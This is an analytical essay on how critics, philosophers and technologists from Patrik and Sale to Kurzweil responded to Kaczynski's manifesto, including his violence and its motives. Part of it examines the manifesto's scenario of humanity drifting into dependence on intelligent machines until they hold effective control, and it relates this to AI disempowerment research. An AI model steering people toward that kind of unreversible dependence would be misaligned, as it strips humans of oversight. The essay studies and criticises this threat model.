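# How Technologists and Philosophers Have Engaged with the Unabomber Manifesto

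## The manifesto, its author and how it came to be printed

*Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) is an essay of about 35,000 words by Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people with bombs and then threatened to kill again unless newspapers printed the essay. Most people know it as the Unabomber manifesto. In its 232 numbered paragraphs, Kaczynski argues that modern technology destroys human freedom, that no reform can save that freedom, and that people should therefore bring down industrial society.

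Technologists and philosophers have been among the manifesto's closest readers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted it in a 1999 book, the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted it in a 2000 magazine essay, and the philosopher David Skrbina exchanged letters with Kaczynski in prison. Others have taught it, traced its sources, or objected to debating it.

### The author and the bombings

Kaczynski was an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, until 1969. From 1971 he lived alone outside Lincoln, Montana, in a cabin without electricity or running water, according to HISTORY.com's *Unabomber (Ted Kaczynski)* (2018). Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* identifies the dead as Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray,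 who ran a forestry trade association. Time (2013) explains that the nickname "Unabomber" came from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) shorthand for the case, which combined the early targets, universities and airlines.

People in computing later quoted the manifesto, although its author had tried to kill computer scientists. In 1982, a bomb meant for the head of Vanderbilt University's computer science department injured a secretary instead (Mamamia, *For 17 years, the 'Unabomber' wreaked havoc in America*, 2026). In 1993, another badly wounded David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale.

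### Printing, arrest and the question of motive

The Washington Post received the manuscript on 28 June 1995, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press; the New York Times also received it. Kaczynski offered to end the bombings if the text was published. Otherwise, he threatened to send a bomb to an unspecified destination "with intent to kill", a phrase the two publishers quoted in their joint statement (reproduced in Poynter, 2015).

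The papers took nearly three months to decide. They ran excerpts on 2 August. On 13 September the publishers, Donald Graham of the Post and Arthur Sulzberger Jr. of the Times, met Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh, who both urged them to print the whole manifesto. According to the Independent, only the Post carried it because the Times could produce a special insert only for its Sunday edition, and neither publisher wanted to give the bomber the 600,000 extra copies that Sunday would bring. The manifesto came out on Tuesday 19 September as an eight-page section of the Post, and the two papers shared the cost.

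The publishers said they printed the manifesto for public safety. The FBI also wanted help identifying its author, and asked the public to read the text for clues. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that some media experts and academics questioned the decision, while a number of newspaper editors cautiously supported it. People have argued ever since about whether the papers rewarded murder with attention.

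Kaczynski wrote that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression. He reasoned that if he had never done anything violent, publishers would probably have turned the essay down, and the few people who read it would soon have forgotten it.

As hoped, a reader recognised the author. Linda Patrik, the wife of Kaczynski's brother David, was the first to suspect Kaczynski. David doubted it until he compared the text with his brother's old letters; A&E's *The Unabomber Manifesto* (2025) also points to a 1971 essay in which Kaczynski had made much the same case. In January 1996 David approached the FBI through a lawyer. The ABA Journal records that agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April. He pleaded guilty in 1998, received four life sentences, and went on writing letters and books from prison. HSToday's *‘Unabomber’ Ted Kaczynski Dies at Age 81* reported that he died in 2023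 at a federal prison medical centre in North Carolina.

In court, both legal teams gave reasons not to treat the essay as an explanation of the bombings. Kaczynski's lawyers, over his vehement objections, attributed the bombings to serious mental illness, and a defence psychiatrist gave a provisional diagnosis of schizophrenia. The prosecutors called him sane and argued in their 1998 sentencing memorandum that his ideology was a cover for hatred and vengeance. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Sean Fleming (2024) tested both accounts against the journals, drafts and letters held in two university archives. He found good evidence of depression and anxiety but little of delusion. The prosecutors had quoted a journal entry from April 1971 in which Kaczynski called his motive "simply personal revenge". Fleming points out that, a few lines later, Kaczynski says he wants revenge on the "whole scientific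 and bureaucratic establishment" for what it was doing to freedom. Fleming concludes that psychology may help explain why Kaczynski became violent, but that his ideas are needed to explain why he chose scientists and executives over people he had private grudges against.

That seems right, and it makes the essay relevant to the crimes, but it does not settle whether anything in the essay is true. Even a firm diagnosis of madness would not have settled that, because calling a claim false based on its source, without looking at the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy.

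### The argument

Kaczynski wrote as "we" and signed as FC, for Freedom Club, a group with no other members. About a fifth of the paragraphs attack what he calls leftism, though his argument against technology does not depend on them. He treats leftism as a psychological type more than a set of policies, and as a symptom of the problems he describes.

The manifesto starts from the claim that people need to go through what Kaczynski calls the power process, which means having goals that take effort, making the effort, and attaining at least some of them. Most people, he says, also need autonomy, by which he means acting on their own initiative, alone or in a small group. A hunter who has to find his own dinner goes through the power process. Kaczynski expects a man who could have anything by wishing for it, and so never had to make an effort, to enjoy himself for a while, then grow bored and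 perhaps end up clinically depressed. He argues that modern society leaves people too few needs that they can satisfy, but only with serious effort. They get food and shelter in return for turning up at work and obeying, while their safety depends on things an ordinary person cannot change, such as how well strangers run a nuclear power plant.

People fill the gap with surrogate activities, Kaczynski's term for the pursuit of artificial goals for the sake of fulfilment. His example is the Japanese emperor Hirohito, who never had to work for his food and became a distinguished marine biologist. To test whether a pursuit is a surrogate activity, Kaczynski imagines that the person had to spend most of his time and energy meeting his physical needs, in ways that used his mind and body and held his interest. If he would not then feel seriously deprived because he never attained his goal, the pursuit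 is a surrogate activity. Kaczynski is "pretty certain" that Hirohito would not have felt deprived if he had never learned the anatomy of sea creatures.

Kaczynski applies the same test to scientists in general. He argues that curiosity cannot be what drives chemists, because a chemist who had gone into insurance for lack of funds would have cared about insurance and not about chemical compounds. He also rejects the wish to benefit humanity as a motive, since scientists work keenly on dangerous things. He concludes that they work for the fulfilment, so research will continue whatever it does to everyone else. This is one of the weaker parts of the essay, because the test depends on how people would feel in a life they have not led, and Kaczynski assumes the answer.

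Much of Kaczynski's argument depends on his definition of freedom as the opportunity to go through the power process with real goals and without interference or supervision, especially from any large organisation. He thinks a society's economic and technical structure affects this freedom more than constitutional rights do. By this standard, a citizen who votes, worships as she likes and says what she pleases is still unfree if distant institutions control her food, shelter and security, even if she is content. Kaczynski says he would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied, because he finds surrogate activities demeaning. Surveys of happiness could therefore weaken his psychological claims but not this part of his argument.

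Kaczynski argues that people can't simply decline the technologies that take away their freedom, because the overall course of technology is not under human control, even though people choose how to use particular tools. Philosophers of technology call this thesis technological autonomy, which is different from the personal autonomy in the power process. His main example is the car. At first nobody had to own one, and those who did could go farther and faster than before. Then cities changed shape around the car, until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops. Drivers had to have licences and insurance, and people on foot had to wait at traffic lights. Nobody chose this result, although each buyer had made a free and sensible choice. It is also hard to undo, because individuals and then whole economies come to depend on each new technique and give it up only for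 a more advanced one.

From there he argues that reform must fail. The parts of modern technology depend on one another, so a society cannot keep advanced medicine without the chemistry, computing and rich industrial economy that support it. Laws and ethical codes restricting a technique eventually lapse, but the technique remains available. Researchers are also rewarded for pressing on, while their opponents have the discouraging task of preventing a loss. He bases these points on five "principles" of history, including that small changes to a long-term trend do not last and that nobody can predict the results of large ones. Kaczynski concedes that the principles are rules of thumb with exceptions, which is too weak a basis for his firm conclusion that freedom and technology are incompatible.

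Kaczynski expects that within 40 to 100 years (2035 to 2095, counting from 1995), the industrial system will either break down under its own stresses or gain enough control over human behaviour to survive. He thinks this control would come through drugs, schooling, propaganda and genetic engineering rather than from a dictator. Each step would be a humane answer to a real problem, such as a parent's wish to spare a child a hereditary disease. In the passage on intelligent machines that Kurzweil quoted, Kaczynski asks what would follow if machines came to do everything better than people, and foresees either dependence on the machines' decisions or rule by a small elite. If artificial intelligence fails, he expects people's work to become increasingly specialised and demanding. He thinks genetic engineering will probably change human beings beyond recognition over centuries.

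Kaczynski wants a worldwide revolution against the economic and technological basis of society, not against governments. Its ideal is wild nature. He says the revolution "may or may not" use violence, and he has no plan for what should follow. People often call him a Luddite, a word that originally meant an English machine-breaker of the 1810s. The modern term, neo-Luddite, covers opponents of technology who are mostly peaceful and seldom want such sweeping change.

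### Diagnosis, forecast and prescription

The essay contains a diagnosis (technology destroys freedom), a forecast (people will be controlled much more tightly or replaced by machines) and a prescription (revolution against industrial society). Kaczynski presents them as a single connected argument, but they are fairly easy to separate, and most of his later readers have accepted some parts and rejected others.

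The forecast about machines, for instance, does not depend on the theory of the power process. Someone who likes modern life and is happy to spend it on surrogate activities can still worry that people will hand over one decision after another to machines until they can no longer take them back. Such a reader may also want a much narrower remedy, as Joy did when he proposed "relinquishment", which meant stopping development of only the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

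Kaczynski's prescription depends on two premises beyond his diagnosis, that reform cannot work and that the loss of freedom is worse than what a collapse would do to people. He admits that if the breakdown is sudden, many people will die, because the world cannot feed its population without advanced technology. He answers this objection by arguing that the system may well collapse anyway, and that the bigger it grows, the worse the collapse will be. He also argues that freedom and dignity matter more than a long life, and that the system's survival might cause as much suffering as its end. The first argument works only if collapse is coming in any case, yet his own forecast leaves open that the system will survive. If it would otherwise survive, he has to rely on a guess about comparative suffering and on a ranking of values that the people who would starve have not been asked to share.

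Kaczynski's principles of history also weaken his case for revolution. If nobody can foresee the consequences of a large social change, that counts against revolutionaries at least as much as against reformers. He partly accepts this and says he aims only to destroy the existing society. But he also predicts that people afterwards would live close to nature and that local communities would tend to gain autonomy, although his third principle implies that such forecasts are unreliable. Near the end he grants that some of his statements "may be flatly false", though he stands by the general outline.

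The bombings do not follow from the essay's diagnosis, its forecast or its call for revolution. The revolution Kaczynski calls for need not be violent. His only argument in the essay for killing Scrutton, Mosser and Murray comes in a passage about the mass media, where he defends the bombings as a way to get readers.

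## The first readers: critics and political theorists, 1995–1998

Linda Patrik, Kaczynski's sister-in-law, was one of the first philosophers to read the manifesto closely, and she did so to find out who had written it. She taught philosophy at Union College in New York State and described the episode in an interview with the college (1998). She had never met Kaczynski but knew him from family stories and from his letters, which had worried her so much in 1991 that her husband David took them to a psychiatrist. In the summer of 1995 she was in Paris, reading about the bombings every day in the Herald Tribune. Several details seemed to fit her brother-in-law, including the bomber's woodworking, the cities involved and the hatred of technology.

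In mid-October, about a month after the Washington Post printed the manifesto, a colleague downloaded it for her. She told him she was going to teach a course on environmental ethics. She said she knew at once that Ted had written it. Its hostility to technology was as extreme as his own views and way of life, and its criticisms of liberals resembled his attacks on his parents. David was not sure. They spent a month comparing the text with old letters, then another month deciding whether to send both to a retired FBI agent for analysis. In his report, which came around New Year's Eve, he put the chance of a common author at 40 to 60 per cent, above the 25 per cent at which the couple had agreed to go to the FBI.

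Patrik was reasoning from the manifesto's ideas to its author, which is legitimate because opinions are evidence of who wrote them. The genetic fallacy is judging ideas by their source. In the interview, she did not discuss whether the manifesto's argument was good. Asked what she had learned as a philosopher, she said she had "lost respect for tremendous intellect", which she now thought dangerous in people without heart or loving relationships. She had been writing a book about self-interest before the case, but afterwards thought that some ethical decisions have nothing to do with it.

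### Wright and Sale in 1995

The journalist Robert Wright was among the readers who had already begun to assess the argument, though he had only the excerpts of August 1995. His Time essay, *The Evolution of Despair* (Wright, 1995), took up Kaczynski's claim that people suffer because they live in conditions radically different from those in which the species evolved. Wright agreed, and thought that evolutionary psychology, which explains mental traits by natural selection, could give the claim better support. He reported that rates of depression were doubling about every ten years in some industrial countries, and that the Old Order Amish, who do without cars and electricity, suffered depression at less than a fifth of the rate of people in nearby Baltimore.

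But Wright and Kaczynski explained the trouble differently. Kaczynski complains that many modern people are "oversocialized", meaning that they have absorbed society's moral code so deeply that ordinary impulses make them feel guilty. Wright thought the bigger problem was that people are undersocialised. Natural selection favoured affection, gratitude and trust because cooperation helped human ancestors to survive, and even guilt helped to keep friendships going. People who live alone, drive everywhere and watch television for 28 hours a week (the American average at the time) get little chance to use these social feelings. A quarter of American households consisted of one person, up from 8 per cent in 1940.

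On Wright's account, reform can do some good. He suggested workplace nurseries, public parks and neighbourhoods where people would meet on foot, and he was willing to accept slightly slower economic growth to get them. He admitted that these measures would not bring back the extended family. The historian Daniel Kevles had objected in the New Yorker that most people do not want to live in a pre-industrial society, and Wright answered that they could still learn from one.

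His evidence fits both diagnoses, however. Amish farmers have close communities, but they also have hard, necessary work with visible results, which is more or less what Kaczynski means by the power process. Either could explain why they are less depressed. In the full manifesto, Kaczynski does list the breakdown of the extended family, the village and the tribe among the causes of modern unhappiness, but he thinks the disruption of the power process matters more.

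The FBI asked Kirkpatrick Sale to review the full manuscript because he had recently published *Rebels Against the Future*, a history of the Luddites, and had taken to smashing computers in public. His article in The Nation reached newsstands just as the manifesto came out. In it, he urged the newspapers to print the text and told editors not to worry about its effect as propaganda, because it was a "woodenly written term paper" that would put most readers to sleep. David Watson quoted these remarks in *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996), an essay he wrote under the name T. Fulano for the Detroit anarchist paper Fifth Estate.

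Sale regretted the bad writing because he considered the manifesto's main point, that industrialism has been a disaster for humanity, "absolutely crucial". He also complained that the author had a manipulative idea of politics and little grasp of ecology, and that he never acknowledged those who had made the case before him, including the long Luddite tradition and modern critics of technology such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul.

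Sale's best objection was that he could not work out what kind of revolution the author wanted, though he accepted that reform was insufficient (reprinted by The Nation as *April 3, 1996*, 2015). Kaczynski writes that the revolution might consist only of a change in attitudes, followed by a gradual and fairly painless disintegration of the industrial system. Elsewhere he wants the system's remnants "smashed beyond repair" and takes the French and Russian revolutions as models. This ambiguity is serious because a slow, painless decline might spare the people who, by Kaczynski's own admission, would die in a sudden collapse. Nobody can judge how much harm his revolution would do until he says which of the two he means.

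The day after the manifesto appeared, an opinion writer in the Los Angeles Times also found its language wooden and its logic murky, but thought most terrorists were not madmen (*Heed the Message, Not the Messenger*, 1995). The writer argued that people who feel a huge, manipulative system has taken away control of their lives may come to see violence as the only way to hurt it, and wanted readers to look harder at the conditions behind such hatred. Those conditions might help explain why someone becomes a bomber, but that doesn't show that he has understood them correctly, and a great many people live under them without hurting anyone.

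### Whether it matters that the ideas are old

Other readers have repeated Sale's complaint that the manifesto lacks originality. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) quotes Stephen Hayward, who found Kaczynski's thinking about technology "neither original nor wholly ill-founded" and traced much of it to Ellul, with whom Kaczynski had corresponded. The philosopher David Skrbina later replied to Sale that a lack of originality does not weaken an argument.

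Skrbina is right as a point of logic. If Ellul gave good reasons for thinking that nobody controls the overall course of technology, they are still good reasons when Kaczynski repeats them. In *Technological Slavery*, a collection of his writings, Kaczynski (2010) even presented having predecessors as a strength. He insisted that his fear of a technological disaster was "not an eccentric opinion", and he traced the idea that technology is autonomous back through Ellul to the Mexican thinker Samuel Ramos in 1934 and to Samuel Butler in the 1860s.

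But Kaczynski can draw on his predecessors' arguments only for the diagnosis he shares with them, and he has to make the case for collapse himself. He wrote in the same foreword that he knew of no conventionally published writer who had explicitly concluded that the collapse of technological society was the only way out. He put this down to timidity. That may be right, but Ellul and Mumford had thought about technology for decades, and they may have stopped short of his conclusion because they saw something wrong with it. Ellul, as Mosaic notes, never became an anti-technology radical.

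Sale's complaint also matters to readers, who can get most of the case against technology from Ellul and Mumford. A writer who ignores his predecessors can miss their objections too, and Watson gave an example. Kaczynski defended the killings as a way to be heard above the mass media. In his book on propaganda, Ellul agreed that only propaganda can respond effectively to propaganda, but he warned that one's own propaganda affects the personality in exactly the same way as the enemy's. Kaczynski does not answer this warning in the manifesto.

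### Weinstein's praise and Watson's rejection

Michael Weinstein, a political theorist at Purdue University, gave the manifesto its warmest early review in a newspaper article after Kaczynski's arrest. He had deliberately ignored it at first, explaining that political theorists learn to be sceptical of ideas that circulate because somebody has used force. After a student pressed him to look at it and a colleague gave him a copy, he called it the "most profound work of social theory" he had read in the Clinton era.

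Kaczynski's forecast impressed Weinstein. In Weinstein's summary, until the twentieth century people had to fit their tools and organisations to the limits of the human body and mind. Now they have built a technological life-support system that is increasingly able to produce organisms better suited than humans to looking after it. Barring an environmental or other catastrophe, genetic engineering, behaviour modification and artificial intelligence will turn people into manufactured products, and eventually something else will replace them. Weinstein knew that science fiction writers and other social theorists had already described such a future. He admired Kaczynski for confronting it directly and for refusing to assume that society could keep the good technologies and drop the bad ones.

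He did not recommend the alternative. He thought people could either wait in a technological "hospice society" for androids to replace them or fight their way back to something like the Roman Empire or medieval Europe, where most would not survive long. "In any case, our jig is up," he concluded. The article is striking but short, and Weinstein gave almost no reasons for thinking that these were the only choices.

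Weinstein also played down the manifesto's talk of wild nature. Following Sale, he called it propaganda, a myth that the author did not believe but hoped would win popular support. That goes too far. Kaczynski does recommend nature partly because the ideal is likely to appeal to people, but he could also have believed in it.

Watson, somewhat irritated by Sale's review, thought the same passages placed Kaczynski close to deep ecology, the view that nature has value apart from its use to people, but only to a misanthropic version of it. He also corrected Sale's claim that the manifesto's author never mentioned the likelihood that industrial society would collapse by itself. Kaczynski discusses this at some length.

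Watson had a personal reason to be annoyed. Sale had guessed in print that Fifth Estate was the bomber's main influence, at a time when the FBI was investigating radical environmentalists and seeking journals' subscription lists. The paper's staff found no sign of the Unabomber among their subscribers and nothing like the manifesto among their rejected manuscripts. Such guesses were hard to check in the 1990s because, as Fleming points out, the University of Michigan did not open its collection of Kaczynski's papers to the public until 2000.

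Watson believed that industrial capitalism was destroying the living world, and he found worthwhile insights in the manifesto, but he thought its idea of freedom suited a Robinson Crusoe. He argued that if everything beyond the struggle for food, clothing and shelter is a surrogate activity, then so is most of what people do with and for one another, and he suspected that Kaczynski was protesting against society of any kind. Watson was especially troubled that Kaczynski listed racial equality, helping the poor, peace and kindness to animals among the official values that serve the industrial system. He replied that some of these values are far older than industry and that people will need them to resist technological domination.

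Watson's sharpest criticism turned one of Kaczynski's warnings against him. Kaczynski predicts that people will become so dependent on machines that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Watson answered that people already are, and that Kaczynski is proposing exactly this suicide. The objection is strong, unless a worse collapse is coming anyway. Watson compared Kaczynski to an International Monetary Fund consultant who prescribes "shock therapy" and accepts that some people will starve to make the economy healthier in the long run.

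Watson also thought the killings had failed as publicity, because the media absorbed them. By 1996 there were Unabomber sweatshirts, bumper stickers and a website with a game called "Find the Unabomber". Watson observed that few people had read more than excerpts of the manifesto. He asserted, with little argument, that lasting change required majorities working openly together, and that a campaign to bring about collapse would probably drive frightened people closer to the state.

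Other anarchists were more sympathetic to Kaczynski. John Zerzan praised his critique but judged mail bombs "too random", and a reader complained in a letter to Fifth Estate (1997) that Watson had offered Kaczynski too little solidarity.

Most of these early responses were opinion pieces, reviews or polemics, though Fleming counts Timothy Luke's 1996 article in the journal *Telos* among the few scholarly treatments of Kaczynski's ideology. More than twenty years later, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen wrote in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that nobody had yet subjected Kaczynski's ideas to careful philosophical criticism. That is a little unfair to Wright and Watson, who both found real weaknesses in the argument, although neither went through its premises one by one.

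### Wilson and the question of sanity

Watson also asked whether the bomber was mad, and who was in a position to say so. He contrasted Kaczynski, who might face execution for killing three people, with General Colin Powell, whom Americans admired after a war that had killed and injured vastly more. But he thought the comparison had limits, since a man who spends almost two decades posting bombs is "one variety of maniac". He quoted the technology investor Esther Dyson, who told the New York Times Magazine in 1996 that the Unabomber was a maniac and that he was asking valid questions.

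By the time of the trial, the manifesto had become evidence about Kaczynski's mental state. Alston Chase wrote in *Harvard and the Making of the Unabomber* (The Atlantic, 2000) that prosecution psychiatrists cited it as proof of sanity, while defence experts and many journalists had come to see it as a symptom of severe mental illness. Since both sides could use the same document, it probably proved little without other evidence.

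James Q. Wilson, a former president of the American Political Science Association, joined the dispute in January 1998 with a New York Times article, which the Deseret News reprinted as *Kaczynski's Actions Prove He Is Not Insane*. Kaczynski had named him in the manifesto as an eminent social scientist who stressed the importance of socialising people, and Wilson studied the text carefully after learning this. A court-appointed psychiatrist, Sally Johnson, was then examining Kaczynski to see whether he was competent to stand trial. Competence required him to understand the charges rationally and be able to consult rationally with his lawyers. Wilson argued that Kaczynski almost certainly met this test and that the court should let him conduct his own defence if he wished.

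Part of his evidence was the prose, which he found clear, precise and calm. If this was the work of a madman, he wrote, then the writings of many political philosophers, including Rousseau, Paine and Marx, were "scarcely more sane". Fleming quotes the New York Times wording, which includes the three names that the Deseret News cut.

Wilson was assessing whether Kaczynski could reason, not whether he was right, though later writers often quote the comparison with Rousseau, Paine and Marx as praise. He said that some people might find the manifesto's opening claim absurd, even irrational, and he called the rest carefully reasoned only "once you grant" that claim and are prepared to tolerate the revolution the manifesto recommends. An argument can be well reasoned even if its premise is false. Fleming likewise says that Wilson was certainly not defending Kaczynski's ideas.

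Wilson's argument for sanity has a weakness: orderly reasoning cannot show that a person is free of delusions, since the delusion may be the premise. One of his own examples illustrates this. The federal test of insanity descends from the case of Daniel M'Naghten, who in 1843 believed that the British prime minister was conspiring to kill him, set out to shoot the prime minister, and killed the minister's secretary by mistake. M'Naghten's conduct also makes a certain sense if you grant his first assumption. Kaczynski could also write very differently from the calm author Wilson described. Patrik had read his furious letters to his mother, and Johnson, quoted in *Harvard and the Making of the Unabomber*, wrote that Kaczynski had "intertwined" his belief that society was bad with intense anger at his family.

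The lack of originality that Sale had complained about is better evidence that the premise was not a delusion. Kaczynski believed that technology was destroying human freedom, and Ellul and Mumford had argued much the same in widely read and respected books, whereas M'Naghten's plot was a private fantasy. According to Fleming, the legal scholar Michael Mello, who corresponded with Kaczynski at length, called the evidence for paranoid schizophrenia "surprisingly flimsy" unless opposing technology, being willing to kill for that cause and living as a recluse together amount to a mental illness.

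Doubts about the author's sanity could not settle whether the manifesto's arguments were sound. They were a fair reason to hesitate before reading 35,000 words by a stranger, but once the manifesto was published, anyone could check its reasoning. Sale's and Watson's objections to the revolution he proposed hold whether or not he was sane.

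## Ray Kurzweil's use of the manifesto in 1999

Weinstein admired Kaczynski for facing a future in which something else replaces people. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a fairly similar future and looked forward to most of it, but he quoted three paragraphs of the manifesto as a challenge to his own view.

In the 1970s Kurzweil developed software that could recognise print in any typeface and used it in a machine that read books aloud to blind people. In the book he predicted that before the end of the twenty-first century humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet, unless the word "human" came to cover some machines. He also predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by about 2020, that people would be connecting computers directly to their brains by 2029, and that there would be no clear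 line between people and computers by 2099.

In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle described the book as an extended reflection on Moore's Law, the observation that the power of computer chips grows exponentially. Kurzweil expected chips to reach their physical limits around 2020, but he thought another technology would then continue the growth because of what he called the Law of Accelerating Returns. His belief that nobody is going to stop technology depends on this law, and Searle pointed out that Kurzweil had invented it himself.

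### How Kurzweil presented the passage

The quotation comes in a chapter about the state of computing in 1999. Kurzweil put it directly under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", without introduction, and named Kaczynski only at the end. According to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), readers of the printed book did not discover who had written the passage until they turned the page.

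Kurzweil may not have deliberately delayed naming the author. He also put the names below the quotations that open his chapters, but those are mostly a line or two long, while this one runs to more than 500 words. Readers could follow the whole argument before they knew that its author was a murderer, which made it harder to dismiss it because of its source. They could also mistake the argument for Kurzweil's own.

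After naming Kaczynski, Kurzweil gave little of the history. He wrote in an endnote that both the New York Times and the Washington Post had published the manifesto. In fact, only the Post had printed it, and Kurzweil did not mention the threat that led the paper to do so.

### The intelligent-machines passage

Kaczynski begins by supposing that computer scientists have built machines that can do everything better than people can. The machines would then presumably do all the work, and people would either let them make all their own decisions or keep control of them.

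If the machines make their own decisions, Kaczynski thinks nobody can guess what they will do, and humanity will be at their mercy. He expects readers to object that people would never be foolish enough to hand over so much power. He replies that machines could gain this power without seizing it or being given it deliberately. As society's problems become more complex and machines more intelligent, people will leave more decisions to machines because the machines' decisions turn out better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running will be too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines will then be in effective control, and people will depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

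If human beings keep control, an ordinary man may still run his own car or computer, but a tiny elite will control the large systems. Kaczynski thinks this is already the case. But the elite will gain better techniques for controlling everyone else and will no longer need their labour. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity. A humane one might use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until everyone else dies out.

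An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might choose to look after people instead. It would meet their physical needs, ensure children grew up in healthy conditions, find everyone a wholesome hobby and give "treatment" to anyone who was dissatisfied. Kaczynski expects such lives to be so purposeless that the elite would have to engineer people either to stop needing the power process or to satisfy that need with a hobby. He says these people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

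### How strong the argument is

The drift into dependence is the best part of the passage. It works like Kaczynski's example of the car, in which each buyer makes a sensible choice and nobody chooses the result. The drift could happen without malice from the machines or stupidity from people, and the machines would only have to be better than people at the decisions on which food, electricity and medicine depend.

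The step from complexity to loss of control is doubtful. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still refuse the operation, ask for another surgeon, and notice afterwards whether the treatment worked. Likewise, people who could not run an electricity grid might still decide what they wanted from it, compare rival systems, and replace one that served them badly. They would lose control if they could no longer judge the results or had nothing to replace the machines with. Kaczynski does not show that either would happen, but he gives a good reason to fear it, because people who get better results by delegating have little incentive to maintain the skills they would need to take the decisions back.

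Kaczynski also leaves it unclear what would be wrong with the outcome. By his own account, people hand decisions to machines because they like the results, so their lives may keep improving until they cannot turn back. The machines might later do something terrible, but he says nobody can predict their behaviour. The loss of control might itself be the harm, even if nothing terrible follows. Readers who accept his definition of freedom will think that bad enough, while those who care mainly about welfare will want to know how likely a disaster is.

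AI researchers now make a similar argument about dependence on machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that competition will displace those who refuse to delegate to AI. That paper does not cite Kaczynski, but *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his paragraph on dependence at length.

Kaczynski's account of the elite has more gaps. If the drift into dependence on machines is as hard to resist as he suggests, the elite should drift too, because its members would face the same complex decisions and have the same reason to leave them to machines. Their rule might then only be a stage on the way to general dependence. Kaczynski comes close to admitting this when he writes that even the few people with real power will probably have very limited freedom, nine paragraphs before he supposes that intelligent machines are successfully developed.

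The most important claim about the elite, that people lose their power once nobody needs their work, is plausible. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders, but a ruler who can replace both with machines has less reason to listen to them. That explains only how an elite could get rid of everyone else, and Kaczynski says very little about why it would want to. He calls the masses a "useless burden", yet if machines do all the work, supporting people should take the elite hardly any effort. It is especially strange that a humane elite would want the rest of humanity to die out.

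Kaczynski's comparison with domestic animals depends on his theory of the power process, but his account of the drift into dependence does not. A reader who doubts that life without serious effort must be purposeless could see much of what the "soft-hearted liberals" provide as a comfortable retirement. Compulsory treatment would still be sinister, but Kaczynski thinks it necessary only because he assumes that people could not otherwise bear to live that way.

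Kaczynski also leaves out broadly shared control. Elected governments, courts and public ownership could all exist between a man who controls his own car and an elite that controls every large system. He dismisses these in a few words, asserting that a tiny elite will control the large systems "just as it is today". The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes, thought that governments could tax robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while, although he expected robots to succeed humanity eventually. Kaczynski could reply with the serious argument that votes would matter little once the state no longer needed the voters, but he does not make it in the passage.

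Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, notes that Peter Frase counts one of Kaczynski's outcomes, the extermination of the lower classes, among four possible futures and calls it "exterminism". Samothrakis himself defends nearly the opposite of Kaczynski's forecast, arguing that intelligent machines will increase the hours people work. But he makes an exception for machines that can replace people entirely and reproduce as cheaply, which is close to what Kaczynski supposes at the start. Both forecasts could therefore be right about different periods.

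### The paragraphs Kurzweil did not quote

Kurzweil quoted paragraphs 172 to 174 in full. Just before them, Kaczynski supposes that industrial society has survived the next several decades and come to function smoothly. He then considers, just after the quoted paragraphs, what will happen if computer scientists fail to develop artificial intelligence.

In that case, he expects machines to take over the simpler tasks anyway, leaving a growing surplus of people who cannot learn the skills the remaining jobs require. Those with jobs will need more and more training and will have to be more reliable and docile, like the cells of a giant organism. Society might encourage them to compete for prestige, but very few would gain real power.

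Kaczynski also imagines a mixed scenario in which machines do the important work and people keep busy by serving one another in jobs such as shining shoes, driving taxis, making handicrafts and waiting tables. He finds this contemptible and thinks people would turn to drugs, crime, cults or hate groups unless someone engineered them to put up with it. He offers no evidence in this passage that such jobs drive people to hate groups, and his prediction seems to rest largely on disgust.

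He then concedes that his scenarios "do not exhaust all the possibilities", but says he can envision no plausible ones that are more palatable. This only describes what he could imagine, so it cannot rule out shared control, which he has not discussed. Two paragraphs later he concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences".

In the manifesto, the passage on intelligent machines is part of a case for revolution, which Kaczynski wants readers to accept whether artificial intelligence succeeds or fails. Kurzweil's cut turned the passage into a separate warning about artificial intelligence that readers could take seriously without considering revolution.

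### What Kurzweil conceded and what he rejected

After the quotation, Kurzweil turned to the original Luddites. He sympathized with the English weavers, who took little comfort in the new jobs that machines created for other people. But he thought automation had created more and better jobs than it had destroyed. About 12 million Americans, a third of the population, had jobs in 1870, compared with 126 million, or two thirds, in 1998. Output per head had risen at least tenfold.

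These figures are good evidence against the fear that machines cause permanent mass unemployment, but not against Kaczynski's scenario, in which machines do every job better than people. Kurzweil recognised this difficulty. He described a "skill ladder" on which automation removes jobs at the bottom and adds them at the top, so that people need more and more education. Kaczynski describes much the same process in the paragraph about the failure of artificial intelligence, though Kurzweil counted it as progress. Kurzweil thought the ladder would eventually rise beyond human ability, and people could keep up only by merging with their technology.

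Merging with machines is Kurzweil's real answer to the passage, although he did not present it as one. People who become part of the intelligent machines need not be superfluous and no longer depend on something separate from themselves, but this would help only those who merge. In Kurzweil's chapter on 2099, people without brain implants cannot meaningfully join conversations with people who have them, and special legislation protects the few who still lack implants. Even if they are treated with affection, their position is uncomfortably close to that of the domestic animals Kaczynski described.

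Kurzweil thought Kaczynski had made a "compelling case" about the damage done by industrialisation, but he called the proposed return to nature "neither compelling nor feasible" because there was too little nature left and there were too many people. He exaggerated slightly when he described the proposal as dropping all technology, since Kaczynski expected people to go on farming, herding and fishing. The point about population is sound, but Kaczynski had already admitted that many people would die in a sudden breakdown. A large population would make the collapse terrible, but that does not settle whether someone could bring it about.

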